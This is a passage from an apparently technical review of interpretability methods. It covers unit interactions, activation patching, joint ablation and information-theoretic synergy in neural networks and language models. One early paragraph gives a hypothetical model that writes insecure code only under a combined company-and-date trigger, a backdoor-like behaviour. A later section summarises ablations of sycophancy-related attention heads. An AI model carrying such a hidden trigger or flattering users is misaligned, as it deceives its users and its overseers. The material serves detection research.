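| Addition | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The interaction is positive when both units are needed and negative when either is enough on its own. XOR differs from both cases. Suppose the researcher flips the bits instead of removing them and scores whether the answer is still correct. Flipping one bit makes the answer wrong, but flipping both leaves the XOR unchanged, so the interaction is $1-0-0+1=+2$.

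An interaction effect can vary between inputs. With AND, it is $+1$ when both units are active and 0 otherwise. A model might likewise write insecure code only when a prompt names a certain company and gives a certain date. If each condition holds independently on 1% of prompts, the average interaction over all prompts is 0.0001. Activating the unit for only one condition on a prompt that meets neither would not change the model's behaviour. To find the interaction, a researcher must use prompts that meet both conditions or activate both units together.

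The interaction also depends on the scale of $f$. Suppose two units each add 2 to a logit, so they do not interact on the logit scale. If the logit is 0 without them, the probabilities are 0.98 with both, 0.88 with either one and 0.50 with neither, which gives an interaction of $-0.28$. If the logit is $-4$ without them, the interaction is $+0.28$. The same two units look like an OR in the first case and an AND in the second, only because the function from logits to probabilities is nonlinear.

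### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, classify the connections inside a circuit by how their effects combine. A component that receives several edges forms an AND gate if it needs all of them, an OR gate if any one is enough, and an ADDER gate if their contributions add up. The paper shows that the two standard forms of activation patching detect different gates.

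Noising replaces one activation in a normal ("clean") run with its value from a run on a corrupted input. Denoising restores one clean activation in the corrupted run. Noising detects every edge of an AND gate, since corrupting any of them breaks the gate. It misses OR gates, because the other edge keeps the output on. Denoising detects every edge of an OR gate, since restoring one is enough, but it misses AND gates.

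| Gate | Effect of corrupting $A$ in a clean run | Effect of restoring $A$ in a corrupted run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| ADDER | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Noising $A$ measures $f(\text{both intact})-f(A\text{ removed})$, and denoising $A$ measures $f(B\text{ removed})-f(\text{both removed})$, where "removed" means "corrupted". Their difference is the four-run formula for the interaction effect.

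Search methods that rely on noising miss some or all of the edges of an OR gate. A greedy search such as ACDC tests edges one at a time and permanently removes those that seem unimportant. It removes whichever edge of an OR gate it tests first, after which the other becomes essential and stays. Edge attribution patching scores every edge with all the others intact, so it finds neither. Chen and colleagues confirmed this in a toy transformer with two attention heads, where they could build each gate by hand.

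A circuit needs only one edge of each OR gate to reproduce the model's output, so a faithful and compact circuit will leave the others out. But that circuit is incomplete, because the model can still do the task after a researcher removes the circuit.

The researchers solve this by running both noising and denoising tests. Edges found only by noising count as AND edges, those found only by denoising as OR edges, and those found by both as ADDER edges. They tested this in GPT-2 Small on three tasks (indirect objects, years and grammatical agreement), with three search methods and circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges. For the same number of edges, removing a circuit found with the combined method damaged the model more than removing one found by noising alone, so the combined circuits were more complete.

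The circuits were also more stable across searches with 30 random seeds. For indirect-object circuits of 5,000 edges, the average number of edges that differed between two circuits fell by 127 with ACDC, by 510 with EdgePruning, which learns a mask over the edges, and by only 14.5 with edge attribution patching. Faithfulness clearly improved with edge attribution patching, but was about the same as with noising alone for the other methods.

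In the indirect-object circuit, AND gates mostly joined components with different functions. For example, an induction head, which continues a pattern seen earlier in the text, needed input from both heads that detect repeated words and heads that look at the previous word. OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, as you would expect of spare or interchangeable parts. ADDER gates contributed most to the output.

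The proportions of the gates are much less informative because they depend on the search method. On the same model and tasks, ACDC produced nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges. Edge attribution patching and EdgePruning found far fewer OR edges, and EdgePruning also found few AND edges.

The sorting rule also affects the proportions. It assumes that the noising and denoising circuits should have the same number of edges, because otherwise many ADDER edges end up in the wrong group. But when two circuits are the same size, the number of edges found only in the first equals the number found only in the second, so exact matching would always give equal numbers of AND and OR edges. The paper matched the sizes only approximately, but the near-equality of AND and OR edges under ACDC is still weak evidence about GPT-2 Small.

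The scheme also has no gate for XOR. If the XOR of two bits differs between a clean and a corrupted input, exactly one of the bits must differ. Patching can then reveal only the unit that holds that bit, and the unit that holds the other bit will appear to have no role. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that complete circuits are so far mainly of theoretical value, since they are no more faithful than ordinary ones.

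### Redundant mechanisms and redundant codes

Interaction effects and information measures measure different things, so an OR gate does not always imply redundancy, nor an AND gate synergy. For independent fair bits, an OR target differs from "A but not B" only in how the states are labelled, so its whole-minus-sum score is also $+0.19$ bits. The positive score means that the two bits encode the OR target synergistically, even though the gate looks redundant under ablation.

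| Relationship between $A$ and $B$ | Output | Interaction, both active | Whole-minus-sum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent fair bits | AND | +1 | +0.19 bits |
| Independent fair bits | OR | −1 | +0.19 bits |
| Independent fair bits | Addition | 0 | +0.50 bits |
| Exact copies of a fair bit | AND | +1 | −1 bit |
| Exact copies of a fair bit | OR | −1 | −1 bit |
| Exact copies of a fair bit | Addition | 0 | −1 bit |

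The interaction depends on what the network computes from the units, while the score also depends on how the units vary together across inputs. The score can't be negative when the units are independent, whatever the network computes from them, and it is $-1$ bit for all three gates when the units are exact copies.

Copies with a positive interaction are probably common in networks, because any chain produces them. Suppose unit $A$ detects a property, unit $B$ in a later layer copies $A$, and the output depends on $B$. Removing either unit breaks the chain, so the interaction is $+1$. But each unit alone carries all the information about the property, so a positive interaction is not enough to show that a network uses a compound feature. That also requires evidence that the units together carry more information about the property than either does alone.

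### Interactions between attention heads

Most recent measurements of interaction in language models come from the indirect-object task. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) tested the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name, together with the earlier heads that supply them with position information. All 36 pairs of one S-inhibition head and one earlier head had an AND-like interaction, ranging from 0.004 to 0.503 (the paper reports these as negative because it subtracts in the opposite order). The paired heads work in series, so the result fits the chain described above and is not evidence of a compound feature.

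The same study found that harmful effects, too, can depend on other heads. Two heads in later layers lower the score of the correct name. Ablating one S-inhibition head halved this effect, from 1.25 to 0.62 for one head and from 0.83 to 0.41 for the other. An ablation score for either head therefore partly reflects the earlier S-inhibition head.

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) ablated all 1,024 subsets of ten heads from the circuit and split the effect of each pair into synergy and redundancy. Here these terms describe effects on the output, not information about an input property. The strongest synergy was between induction heads and S-inhibition heads (0.383, against a redundancy of 0.003), which agrees with the AND-like pairs in the other study. Three of the ten heads had almost no effect when patched alone but contributed in pairs.

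The evidence on backup heads conflicts. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), removing the name movers and their backups together (eleven heads) lowered the margin between the two names by 1.30, from 2.57 in the intact model. The losses from removing each head alone add up to only 0.67, so the group behaves like an OR. Random groups of eleven heads were roughly additive, so the result is unlikely to hold for just any eleven heads.

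But *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* found almost no interaction between the name movers and four backup heads that act like them. Each backup head had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were intact. The disagreement could arise because the study covered only some of the backups, or because of differences in the ablation method or the score. The larger effect in the group of eleven may also come from interactions among the backups themselves, which testing each one against the name movers would miss.

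*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) ablated groups of attention heads involved in sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. For one of three kinds of sycophancy, ablating the ten most important heads together had 0.96 times the summed effect of ablating them one at a time, which is close to additive. For the other two kinds, the ratio was between 1.27 and 1.48. The paper interprets this as a sign of dependencies between heads. A ratio above 1 suggests an OR-like dependency, in which some heads can partly compensate for the loss of others.

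The scale may partly explain the group ratios. The paper scores single heads by KL divergence, which for small changes grows with the square of the change. If the group ratios use the same score, two heads that push the logits equally in the same direction would together score four times as high as one alone, even if they acted independently. The ten heads also accounted for only 1.6% to 4.4% of the full layer's effect.

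### Groups of units that contribute together

Testing pairs is practical only when a researcher knows which units to test. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) presents CODEC, a method that uses units' effects on the output to look for groups of them. It starts with each unit's contribution, which combines how active the unit is on an input with how strongly it affects the output for that input, so a highly active unit with no effect on the output has a contribution of zero.

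CODEC works in three steps:

1. For each image, it computes the contribution of every channel in a layer to the network's top logit. (A channel applies the same filter at every position in the image.) The standard version uses Integrated Gradients, which increases the input step by step from a baseline and adds up each unit's effect along the way.
2. It separates positive contributions, which raise the logit, from negative ones.
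3. It trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds its input from a few learned patterns, on the positive contributions. Each pattern, or mode, is a group of channels that tend to contribute on the same images.

The separation in the second step prevents positive and negative contributions at different positions from cancelling. In early layers of ResNet-50, channels with large positive contributions also tended to have large negative ones. This correlation weakened in later layers. Melander and colleagues suggest that early channels need both signs to remove correlations between neighbouring parts of the image, as cells in the retina do.

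To test the modes, the researchers used 50,000 images to find the mode most correlated with each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, then ablated that mode's strongest channels. For the class "black widow", they used the two most correlated modes. Removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only the selected channels left a network that could recognise little except black widows. Across classes, modes built from contributions worked better than modes built from activations and required ablating fewer channels to eliminate a class.

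Results were weaker in ViT-B, a vision transformer, but they clearly show that information can be present without driving the output as expected. In the residual stream, modes built from activations correlated more strongly with the classes than modes built from contributions. But in the deeper half of the network, ablating the activation modes hurt other classes more than the target class. The channels that best indicated a class apparently worked against it, much like the counterweights in the true-or-false task.

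Melander and colleagues also applied CODEC to existing models of the retina, which are small networks trained to predict the responses of 4 to 17 recorded ganglion cells. The first two layers each had eight channels representing cell types. Instead of a top logit, they used a measure of how unusual the combined response was. In these models, different modes drove the same ganglion cell at different times, and when several modes were active together, the image feature the cell responded to depended on the combination. An average over the whole film would mix these features. The models' internal units correlate well with recordings from real cells, but the groups remain hypotheses until someone tests them in a retina.

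Channels in the same mode contribute on the same images, but that doesn't establish how they combine. Suppose two units are both 1, and Integrated Gradients raises them together from 0. If the output is their AND, it stays at 0 for the first half of the path and rises to 1 in the second. If the output is their OR, it rises to 1 in the first half and stays there. The method assigns each unit a contribution of 0.5 in both cases. To distinguish the two, a researcher would have to compare the effect of ablating the whole group with the sum of the effects of ablating each member alone, which the paper does not do.

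CODEC also handles vetoes poorly. A unit that stays at zero along the whole path has a contribution of zero, so CODEC gives no credit to the silence of $b$ in "A but not B". When $b$ is active and suppresses the output, its contribution is negative, and the modes exclude negative contributions. Melander and colleagues suggest including them in future work.

### The cost of testing groups

The number of possible groups grows very quickly with group size. A set of 1,000 units has 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 triples. If one ablated run takes a tenth of a second, testing every pair on a single prompt takes about 14 hours and testing every triple takes 192 days. Testing every pair at a 5% significance threshold would also produce about 25,000 false positives if no pairs interacted.

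Researchers can reduce the cost in several ways, each of which can miss something:

| Approach | Tests for 1,000 units | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt and restore each unit once | 2,000 | Interactions of opposite sign that cancel |
| Remove a known unit or group, then retest every other unit | About 1,000 | Interactions that don't involve the known units |
| Test every subset of ten chosen units | 1,024 | Anything outside the chosen ten |
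| Find groups from contributions, then ablate them | One calculation per input, plus the ablations | Silent units and vetoes |

The first approach measures each unit's total interaction with all the others. This total may be near zero for a unit that needs one partner and can replace another. *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses the second approach to find backups, which makes sense when a researcher already knows the main heads.

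The third is exhaustive only within the chosen set, so its results depend on how the set is chosen. Choosing the ten units with the largest single effects would exclude members of OR gates, because single tests underestimate their effects. Choosing units from an earlier circuit would leave out any that the earlier search missed.

The fourth takes fairly little computing time. Computing contributions for 50,000 images across 16 layers of ResNet-50 took 4.1 hours with Integrated Gradients on one graphics card and 1.3 hours with a simpler method. For Gemma-3n, a language model with 5.4 billion parameters, one short input took 8 seconds with Integrated Gradients and 0.7 seconds with the simpler method. The Gemma-3n test measured only speed, and the researchers haven't yet extracted modes from a language model.

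### Activations outside their natural range

A serious objection to joint ablation is that it may put the network in states it never enters in normal use, so that the result reflects a malfunction. This risk generally grows with the number of units ablated. It also directly affects the measurement of interaction, because three of the four runs use altered activations. For example, when Ahmad and colleagues pushed core neurons beyond their usual range, the response of other neurons was no longer linear.

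Removing two units can produce a more natural state than removing one. If $A$ and $B$ are exact copies, they are either both active or both silent. When they are active, removing both produces a state that occurs often, while removing only one produces a state that never occurs. If instead exactly one unit is active at any time, removing the active one already produces an unnatural state, and removing the silent one changes nothing.

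Researchers can reduce the problem by taking both units' replacement values from a single other input. The pair is then in a joint state that it does produce on that input, although this state may not fit the rest of the network, which is still processing the original input. The two runs that replace only one unit can still create unnatural combinations, so researchers can check how often similar ones occur in the data. Random groups of the same size, as in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, control for the general damage from removing many units, but not for an unusual combination of two particular units.

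Interventions that keep activations within their natural range can't answer some questions. If two units always have the same value, no natural input can show which of them the network uses. An ablation outside that range can show this, but the result describes how the network is connected and may never matter for its behaviour on natural inputs.

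## Estimating pattern synergy from network activations

Joint ablations are expensive, so researchers need a way to decide which groups of units to ablate. Pattern synergy, the specific information of a joint pattern minus that of its parts, could suggest candidates from recorded activations alone. In outline, the method that Schneidman and colleagues used on the retina carries over to artificial networks:

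1. Choose a small group of units and a target, such as whether a sentence contains a negation.
2. Run the network on many labelled inputs and record the units' activations.
3. Turn each activation into one of a few states, such as active or silent.
4. Count how often each joint pattern occurs with each value of the target.
5. Compute the specific information of each pattern and of its parts, and subtract.
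6. Correct for the bias caused by limited data, and compare the scores with those from shuffled data.
7. Confirm the remaining patterns on inputs that played no part in the earlier steps.

### Variation in a deterministic network

A biological neuron responds a little differently each time an animal sees the same film. Brenner and colleagues' method depends on this variation because it measures how reliably an event occurs at particular moments. A network without random components repeats its response exactly, so a given input produces a particular pattern either every time or never.

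If a pattern occurs on a share $p$ of all inputs, the film method gives it $\log_2(1/p)$ bits of information about which input the network received. Any pattern that occurs on 1 input in 1,000 therefore gets 9.97 bits. A deterministic network has no randomly timed events like a biological neuron's spikes, so the method measures only how rare a pattern is.

Pattern synergy about the whole input becomes

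$$\log_2\frac{p(a)\,p(b)}{p(a,b)},$$

which is positive whenever the two states occur together less often than they would by chance. This shows how the units are correlated but not what they encode. The target must therefore be a particular property of the input. Inputs that share the property differ in other ways, and this variation takes the place of the neuron's noise.

Randomness can also come from sampling. A language model usually picks each word at random according to its predicted probabilities, so repeated runs on one prompt produce different activations once their outputs diverge. Finally, the researcher can add noise to the activations, which is one way to address a problem with binning.

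### The dispute over binning

In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby sorted hidden-layer activations into bins and tracked how much information each layer carried about the input and the label during training. Saxe and colleagues and Goldfeld and colleagues later showed that these figures were not estimates of the true mutual information, as Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022) recount in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*. A deterministic network almost always gives different inputs different activations, so a layer's exact activations identify the input. For continuous inputs, the true information about the input is therefore infinite. For discrete inputs, it equals the input's entropy, and the information about the label equals the label's entropy, however well the network is trained. The binned figures measured, at best, how the activations clustered.

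The same problem affects single units. If 10,000 inputs give a neuron 10,000 different activations, its exact activation determines the label of every input in the dataset, and a second neuron can add no information about the label. Synergy appears only after the analyst groups activations into coarser states. The information in those states is well defined, but later layers receive the full activations.

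Binning can only reduce the information a unit seems to carry, but it can create synergy that isn't there. Suppose unit $A$ has four equally common levels, 0 to 3, and the target is whether the level is odd. Unit $B$ is active when $A$ is at level 1 or 2. $A$ alone determines the target. If the analyst sorts $A$ into "low" (0 or 1) and "high" (2 or 3), neither the binned $A$ nor $B$ alone carries any information about the target, but together they determine it, exactly as in XOR, with one bit of synergy. A flexible probe on $A$'s full activation would expose the mistake.

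Ehrlich and colleagues avoid this problem by restricting each neuron they study to four or eight values during both training and analysis, so the states they count are the ones that later layers receive. The network rounds each activation up or down at random in training, with the nearer level more likely, and always rounds to the nearest level in analysis. Goldfeld and colleagues instead add Gaussian noise to each activation, which also limits how much information a layer can carry.

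Neither solution transfers easily to a language model someone else trained. If a researcher adds noise or rounding afterwards, the amount is again arbitrary. Ehrlich and colleagues also limited the rounding to layers with activations in a fixed range, because evenly spaced levels do not suit functions such as ReLU, which has no upper limit. But the researcher can round the chosen units to their binned states while the model runs on a set of inputs. If its performance barely changes, the detail lost in binning probably mattered little on those inputs.

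For ReLU neurons, zero is a natural boundary between active and silent. Other units need a boundary chosen from the data. Timme and Lapish describe two options, bins of equal width and bins with equal numbers of observations. A single outlier can distort equal-width bins. Equal-count bins avoid this problem and give each unit the highest possible entropy, but they do not work for a unit that is exactly zero on 97% of inputs. Timme and Lapish also warn against trying different bins until one gives the expected result. Researchers should fix the bins first, then report whether the finding holds with other bins.

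### Why limited data create false synergy

The simplest way to estimate information is to treat the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. This "plug-in" estimate is usually too high, because it counts chance differences between target values as information. If a pattern occurs $n$ times and the target has $M$ values, the plug-in estimate of the pattern's specific information is too high by about $(M-1)/(2n\ln 2)$ bits.

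In the average over $N$ inputs, the pattern has a weight of $n/N$, so it adds $(M-1)/(2N\ln 2)$ to the bias however common it is. The bias therefore grows with the number of patterns. For $K$ patterns, it is about

$$\frac{(K-1)(M-1)}{2N\ln 2}\ \text{bits},$$

where the $-1$ after $K$ arises because the analyst also estimates the overall frequencies of the target from the data.

Suppose ten binary units carry no information about a balanced binary target, and a researcher records them on 10,000 inputs. The ten units have 1,024 possible patterns, so the estimate of the joint pattern's information about the target has an upward bias of 0.074 bits. For a single unit, the bias is 0.00007 bits. Subtracting the ten single-unit estimates from the joint estimate therefore leaves about 0.073 bits of spurious synergy.

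Ince, Schultz and Panzeri (2015) describe the same danger in *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities*. A code based on spike timing has many more possible responses than one based on spike count, so limited data can make timing seem important even when it isn't.

Their version of the formula counts only the patterns that can occur with each target value. It reduces to the simple formula above if every pattern can occur with every value. In an XOR of two units, each pattern occurs with only one value, and the plug-in estimate is very slightly too low. Subtracting the value given by the simple formula would therefore overcorrect for the most informative patterns.

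The formula also requires each pattern to occur many times with each target value. In the ten-unit example, each pattern occurs with each target value only about five times on average. If all patterns are equally common, the actual bias is about 0.079 bits. For 15 units, the formula gives a bias of 2.4 bits, which is impossible for a target with 1 bit of entropy.

| Binary units | Possible patterns | False information from 10,000 inputs | Inputs for 32 per pattern and target value |
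|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 0.0002 bits | 256 |
| 5 | 32 | 0.002 bits | 2,048 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.08 bits | 65,536 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 0.86 bits | 2.1 million |

(The third column assumes equally common patterns, a balanced target and units that carry no information about it.)

Ince and colleagues simulated eight neurons and found that the bias became negligible at 32 trials per stimulus for each possible response. The last column uses that ratio. Timme and Lapish report a looser rule of thumb of more than ten observations per possible joint state. Even at the ratio of 32, the ten-unit example would still have a bias of 0.011 bits, which matters if the effect is small.

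Data is much easier to collect from language models than from animals, since a researcher can record activations on millions of tokens. But each binary unit added to a group doubles the number of possible patterns, so as groups grow, the amount of data needed soon exceeds what can be collected.

### Correcting the bias

The most direct correction is to calculate the bias and subtract it, using expressions from *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures* (Panzeri and Treves, 1996). These expressions require the number of patterns that can occur with each target value. Counting only the patterns that did occur gives too low a number, so Panzeri and Treves also developed a Bayesian estimate of it.

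Researchers can also check how the estimate changes with the amount of data. Halving the dataset roughly doubles the bias but leaves a true effect unchanged. Ince and colleagues describe a version that computes the information from the full data, two halves and four quarters, then extrapolates to unlimited data. Brenner and colleagues made a similar check for single spikes in the fly by plotting the estimate against the number of repeats, and found that fewer than 350 would have been enough.

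A third method cancels most of the bias before any correction. It uses two versions of the data in which the units no longer vary together among inputs with the same target value. The first version multiplies the probabilities of the single units' states, which are easy to estimate. The second shuffles each unit's states separately among those inputs and has nearly the same bias as the original data. With $R$ as the joint pattern and $Y$ as the target, the estimate is

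$$I_{\text{sh}}=H(R)-H_{\text{ind}}(R\mid Y)+H_{\text{sh}}(R\mid Y)-H(R\mid Y).$$

The two middle terms cancel with unlimited data, and with limited data the bias of the shuffled term offsets that of the last term. Panzeri, Senatore and colleagues (2007), in *Correcting for the sampling bias problem in spike train information measures*, recommend combining this estimate with one of the general corrections. They report that the result is unbiased even with only as many trials per stimulus as possible responses, or 2,048 inputs in the ten-unit example. But the method works best for weakly correlated units, and units in a network may be strongly correlated.

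These corrections apply to the average information, and the terms of a partial information decomposition need separate corrections. For instance, synergy under the minimum rule inherits nearly all of the joint estimate's bias. Analyses of neural data have largely overlooked this problem, according to a conference abstract, *Finite sampling bias correction for discrete partial information decomposition* (2025). Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026) address it in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*.

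*Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition* (Venkatesh, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for high-dimensional data that avoids counting patterns by assuming that the variables are Gaussian. The information then depends only on how the variables are correlated. In the XOR example, the target is uncorrelated with either unit, so a Gaussian analysis would find no information. The method suits distributed codes much better than the compound features that single-unit tests miss.

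### What shuffling can show

To test for false synergy, the researcher shuffles the target labels across inputs, leaves the activity patterns unchanged and repeats the whole calculation. The shuffled data have the same number of each label, but any information that remains is due to chance. In the ten-unit example, nearly all shuffled datasets would give between 0.07 and 0.09 bits, so a measured value of 0.08 bits is no evidence of information, let alone synergy. The share of shuffled datasets that score at least as high as the real one estimates the p-value.

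Shuffling the labels tests only whether the units carry any information about the target. If single units are informative, the result will be significant whether or not the units work in combination. The researcher can instead shuffle each unit's states separately among inputs with the same target value. This preserves each unit's own relationship to the target and removes any other dependence between the units.

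In the "A but not B" example, the pattern $a=1$, $b=0$ had a synergy of 1.58 bits. After this second kind of shuffle, it would still have 0.38 bits. Comparing the two values measures what the units' joint behaviour adds, which a comparison with zero would overstate.

Both kinds of shuffle assume that the inputs are independent. Tokens from the same document are not, because they share a topic and a style. Suppose the target is whether a text is about medicine. Treating 1,000 tokens from one article as 1,000 separate observations makes chance patterns look reliable, and shuffling the labels token by token hides the problem. Researchers should instead move each document's labels together or take one token from each document. Timme and Lapish similarly say that analysts of spike data should often shift spikes only slightly in time, to preserve slow changes in firing rate.

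### Rare patterns and many tests

An average over all patterns can be accurate even if the individual scores are not. A pattern seen only once always appears to determine the target. With a balanced binary target, it scores 1 bit regardless of how it actually relates to the target. Its parts are usually common and score much lower, so the pattern also appears strongly synergistic.

Estimates can still mislead for patterns seen ten times. If such a pattern carries no information about the target, the chance that all ten inputs have the same label is 1 in 512, so about two of 1,024 such patterns would seem to determine the target perfectly. Measured on ten new inputs each, those two patterns would score only about 0.08 bits on average, which is also bias because the true value is zero.

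The Bonferroni method corrects for multiple tests by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests, so testing 1,024 patterns at the 5% level requires a p-value below about 0.00005. A shuffle test cannot establish a p-value smaller than one divided by the number of shuffles, so the researcher would need at least 20,480 shuffles. Even a pattern that always occurs with the same target value must appear at least 16 times to meet this threshold. Searching through many groups of units or several bin sizes adds further tests to correct for.

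It is better to reduce the number of tests first. Researchers can safely drop patterns below a minimum count because the count does not depend on the target. They can then search for synergistic patterns in one part of the data and test only the best few in another. They should set the bins and the minimum count before looking at the second part.

"Held-out" data can also mean inputs that the network did not see in training. Ehrlich and colleagues mostly analysed the training images, which they could treat as a complete population rather than a sample. Late in training, getting information about the labels required reading more neurons together, on average, for test images than for training images. A score from one set may therefore not hold for the other.

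If a pattern is rare because the target property is rare, the researcher can collect extra inputs that have the property. The scores then need adjusting, because specific information depends on how common the property is. Suppose 1% of inputs have the property, and a pattern occurs on 5% of those inputs and on 0.1% of the others. In a balanced sample, the pattern raises the chance of the property from 50% to 98% and carries 0.86 bits. In natural data, it raises the chance from 1% to 34% and carries 1.32 bits. The researcher should estimate how often the pattern occurs in each class, then combine those estimates with the property's natural frequency.

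### Neurons or dictionary features

Learned dictionary features have two practical advantages over neurons. They are meant to be zero on most inputs, so "active" and "silent" are natural states, and far fewer patterns occur. If ten independent features are each active on 3% of inputs, only about 80 of the 1,024 possible patterns will occur in 10,000 inputs, and the bias falls below 0.01 bits. But combinations are rare. Any two of those features will be active together on about nine of the 10,000 inputs, too few to test the pair.

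Dictionary features are also further removed from the network's computation, because a dictionary only approximates the activations and may leave out some of the information in them. It may also hide synergy between neurons by representing their combination as a single feature. Neurons are therefore the safer starting point for MLP blocks, while dictionary features make more sense for the residual stream, which has no preferred axes.

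With either kind of unit, a small group can give a misleading picture of the whole layer. Ehrlich and colleagues point out that information that looks synergistic within a sample of neurons may be available from one neuron outside it. A sample also misses interactions that involve more neurons than it contains. Ehrlich and colleagues prefer to merge neurons into a few larger units that cover the whole layer. This gives upper and lower limits on how many neurons an observer needs on average, but the limits become very loose for large layers. A researcher who finds a synergistic pair can at least check whether any other single unit in the layer already carries the same information.

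In the retinal recordings, silence added the most information between cells that were similar but not the same. This suggests starting with the equivalent pairs in a network, which would be units that are often active together but also often active apart. A researcher can select these pairs from the activations without using the target, so the selection does not bias the later test.

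## Synergy and redundancy measured in trained networks

Researchers began measuring synergy and redundancy in small artificial networks in the 2010s and applied similar measures to large language models in 2026. The most prominent result is a "synergistic core", a set of attention heads in the middle layers whose activity seems to carry information jointly. Another study of attention heads found only redundancy. These results are compatible because the studies measured different things, but neither study measured how units jointly encode a property of the input.

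### Small networks

In *The Partial Information Decomposition of Generative Neural Network Models*, Tax, Mediano and Shanahan (2017) tracked the hidden neurons of small networks during training. In a short first phase, the neurons learned redundant information about the target. They then specialised, and each learned unique information.

Two later studies compared layers. Clauw, Stramaglia and Marinazzo (2022) used the O-information in *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance* and found that redundancy dominated the first layer of a classifier and synergy the last. Ehrlich and colleagues measured how many neurons an observer must read together, on average, to get a piece of information about the label. In their image classifiers, that number fell from one layer to the next and during training. The two findings seem opposed but need not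 conflict, because the O-information measures the net balance between redundancy and synergy, not how many neurons an observer needs.

In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks solving multiple tasks* (2022), Proca and colleagues trained simple networks on several kinds of task. Synergy rose as a network learned more varied tasks, and tasks that combined several sources of information depended most on synergistic neurons. Dropout increased redundancy in the networks.

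All four studies report averages over a dataset, so they do not show which inputs the joint information came from.

### Attention heads as units

Counting joint activity patterns is impractical for a whole language model. Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, therefore reduced each attention head to one number per token. They adapted their procedure from a study of the human brain by Luppi and colleagues:

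1. They gave a model 60 prompts, ten in each of six categories that ranged from correcting grammar to writing an empathetic dialogue. The model generated a 100-token response to each.
2. At every token of the response, they recorded the length of each head's output vector (its L2 norm).
3. For every pair of heads, they applied integrated information decomposition, with one generated token as the time step. They kept two of its 16 terms. "Synergy" was the information that is synergistic at one step and still synergistic at the next, and "redundancy" was the information that is redundant at both.
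4. They averaged both scores over time and prompts, and then over all the partners of each head.
5. They ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy and subtracted one rank from the other.

The norm of head $h_i$ at token $t$ is

$$a(h_i,t)=\Big\lVert \sum_{s} w_i(t,s)\,v_i(s)\Big\rVert_2 .$$

Here $w_i(t,s)$ is the share of the head's attention on position $s$ in the text, and $v_i(s)$ is the vector the head can read from that position. So each head has a series of 100 numbers per prompt.

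In models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, the average rank was highest in the middle layers and lower in the early and late layers. DeepSeek V2 Lite showed the same pattern, although its units were experts, which are alternative MLP blocks, only a few of which are used for each token.

In Pythia-1B, the only model whose training history the researchers examined, training produced this shape. The ranks showed no pattern across layers at the earliest steps, and the peak in the middle layers formed gradually. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues connect their findings with earlier reports of a shift from redundancy to synergy during training, but one of the studies they cite, by Tax and colleagues, found a shift towards unique information.

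The researchers also treated the pair scores as links in a network of heads. The synergy links gave short paths between heads across the model, while the redundancy links formed separate clusters. Luppi and colleagues had found both this contrast and the redundant input and output regions in the human brain. Both sets of results come from the same score, so the meaning of the resemblance depends on what that score measures.

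### A near-replication on mathematical reasoning

Zhang, Shen and colleagues applied almost the same method in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (March 2026). They recorded the same norms while models answered ten questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and computed the same two terms for every pair of heads. They called synergy "composition" and redundancy "preservation".

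In Qwen3-8B, the heads with the highest composition relative to preservation were concentrated in the middle layers. The other models varied:

| Model | Where composition was strongest |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Early to middle layers |
| Qwen3-14B | A broad band of early to middle layers |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Intermediate layers, alternating with preservation |
| Gemma3-12B | A broad and noisy inner region |

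Zhang and colleagues count all of these as the same pattern, because in each model the strongest region lies away from the outermost layers. This test is lenient, since a peak at a random layer would usually pass. In a 36-layer model, for example, 34 layers are neither first nor last. The results are good evidence that inner layers differ from outer ones on this score, but weaker evidence that different models share a core at the same depth.

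The study also covered MLP blocks, which Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues had left for future work. When the researchers scored only the MLP in each layer of Qwen3-8B, composition rose gradually towards the later intermediate layers. Including attention produced a sharper peak. The shape of the profile therefore depends on which parts of a layer the researchers score.

### Redundancy in every triple of heads

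Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in May. The paper derives its measure from a theory that treats heads as players in a game, but the quantity it finally computes is a combination of ordinary entropies. For each of 500 GSM8K questions, Bouchaffra recorded which positions each head attended to most. For three heads in the same layer, the score is

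$$\Delta = H_{12}+H_{13}+H_{23}-H_1-H_2-H_3-H_{123},$$

where $H_{12}$ is the joint entropy of heads 1 and 2, and so on. It is positive if synergy dominates and negative if redundancy does. Every triple that Bouchaffra computed, in GPT-2, BERT and TinyLlama, had a negative score. For three heads in the first layer of GPT-2, it was $-5.403$.

These numbers probably reflect the sample size more than the behaviour of the heads. A sample of 500 questions cannot give an entropy above $\ln 500 = 6.215$ (the paper evidently uses natural logarithms), and the mutual information between almost any two heads in BERT's first layer was exactly 6.215. A head reaches this maximum when its attention gives a different reading for each question. Its reading then determines every other head's reading within the sample, but so would a different random number assigned to each question. Three such heads score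 $3\times6.215-3\times6.215-6.215=-6.215$, which looks like perfect redundancy.

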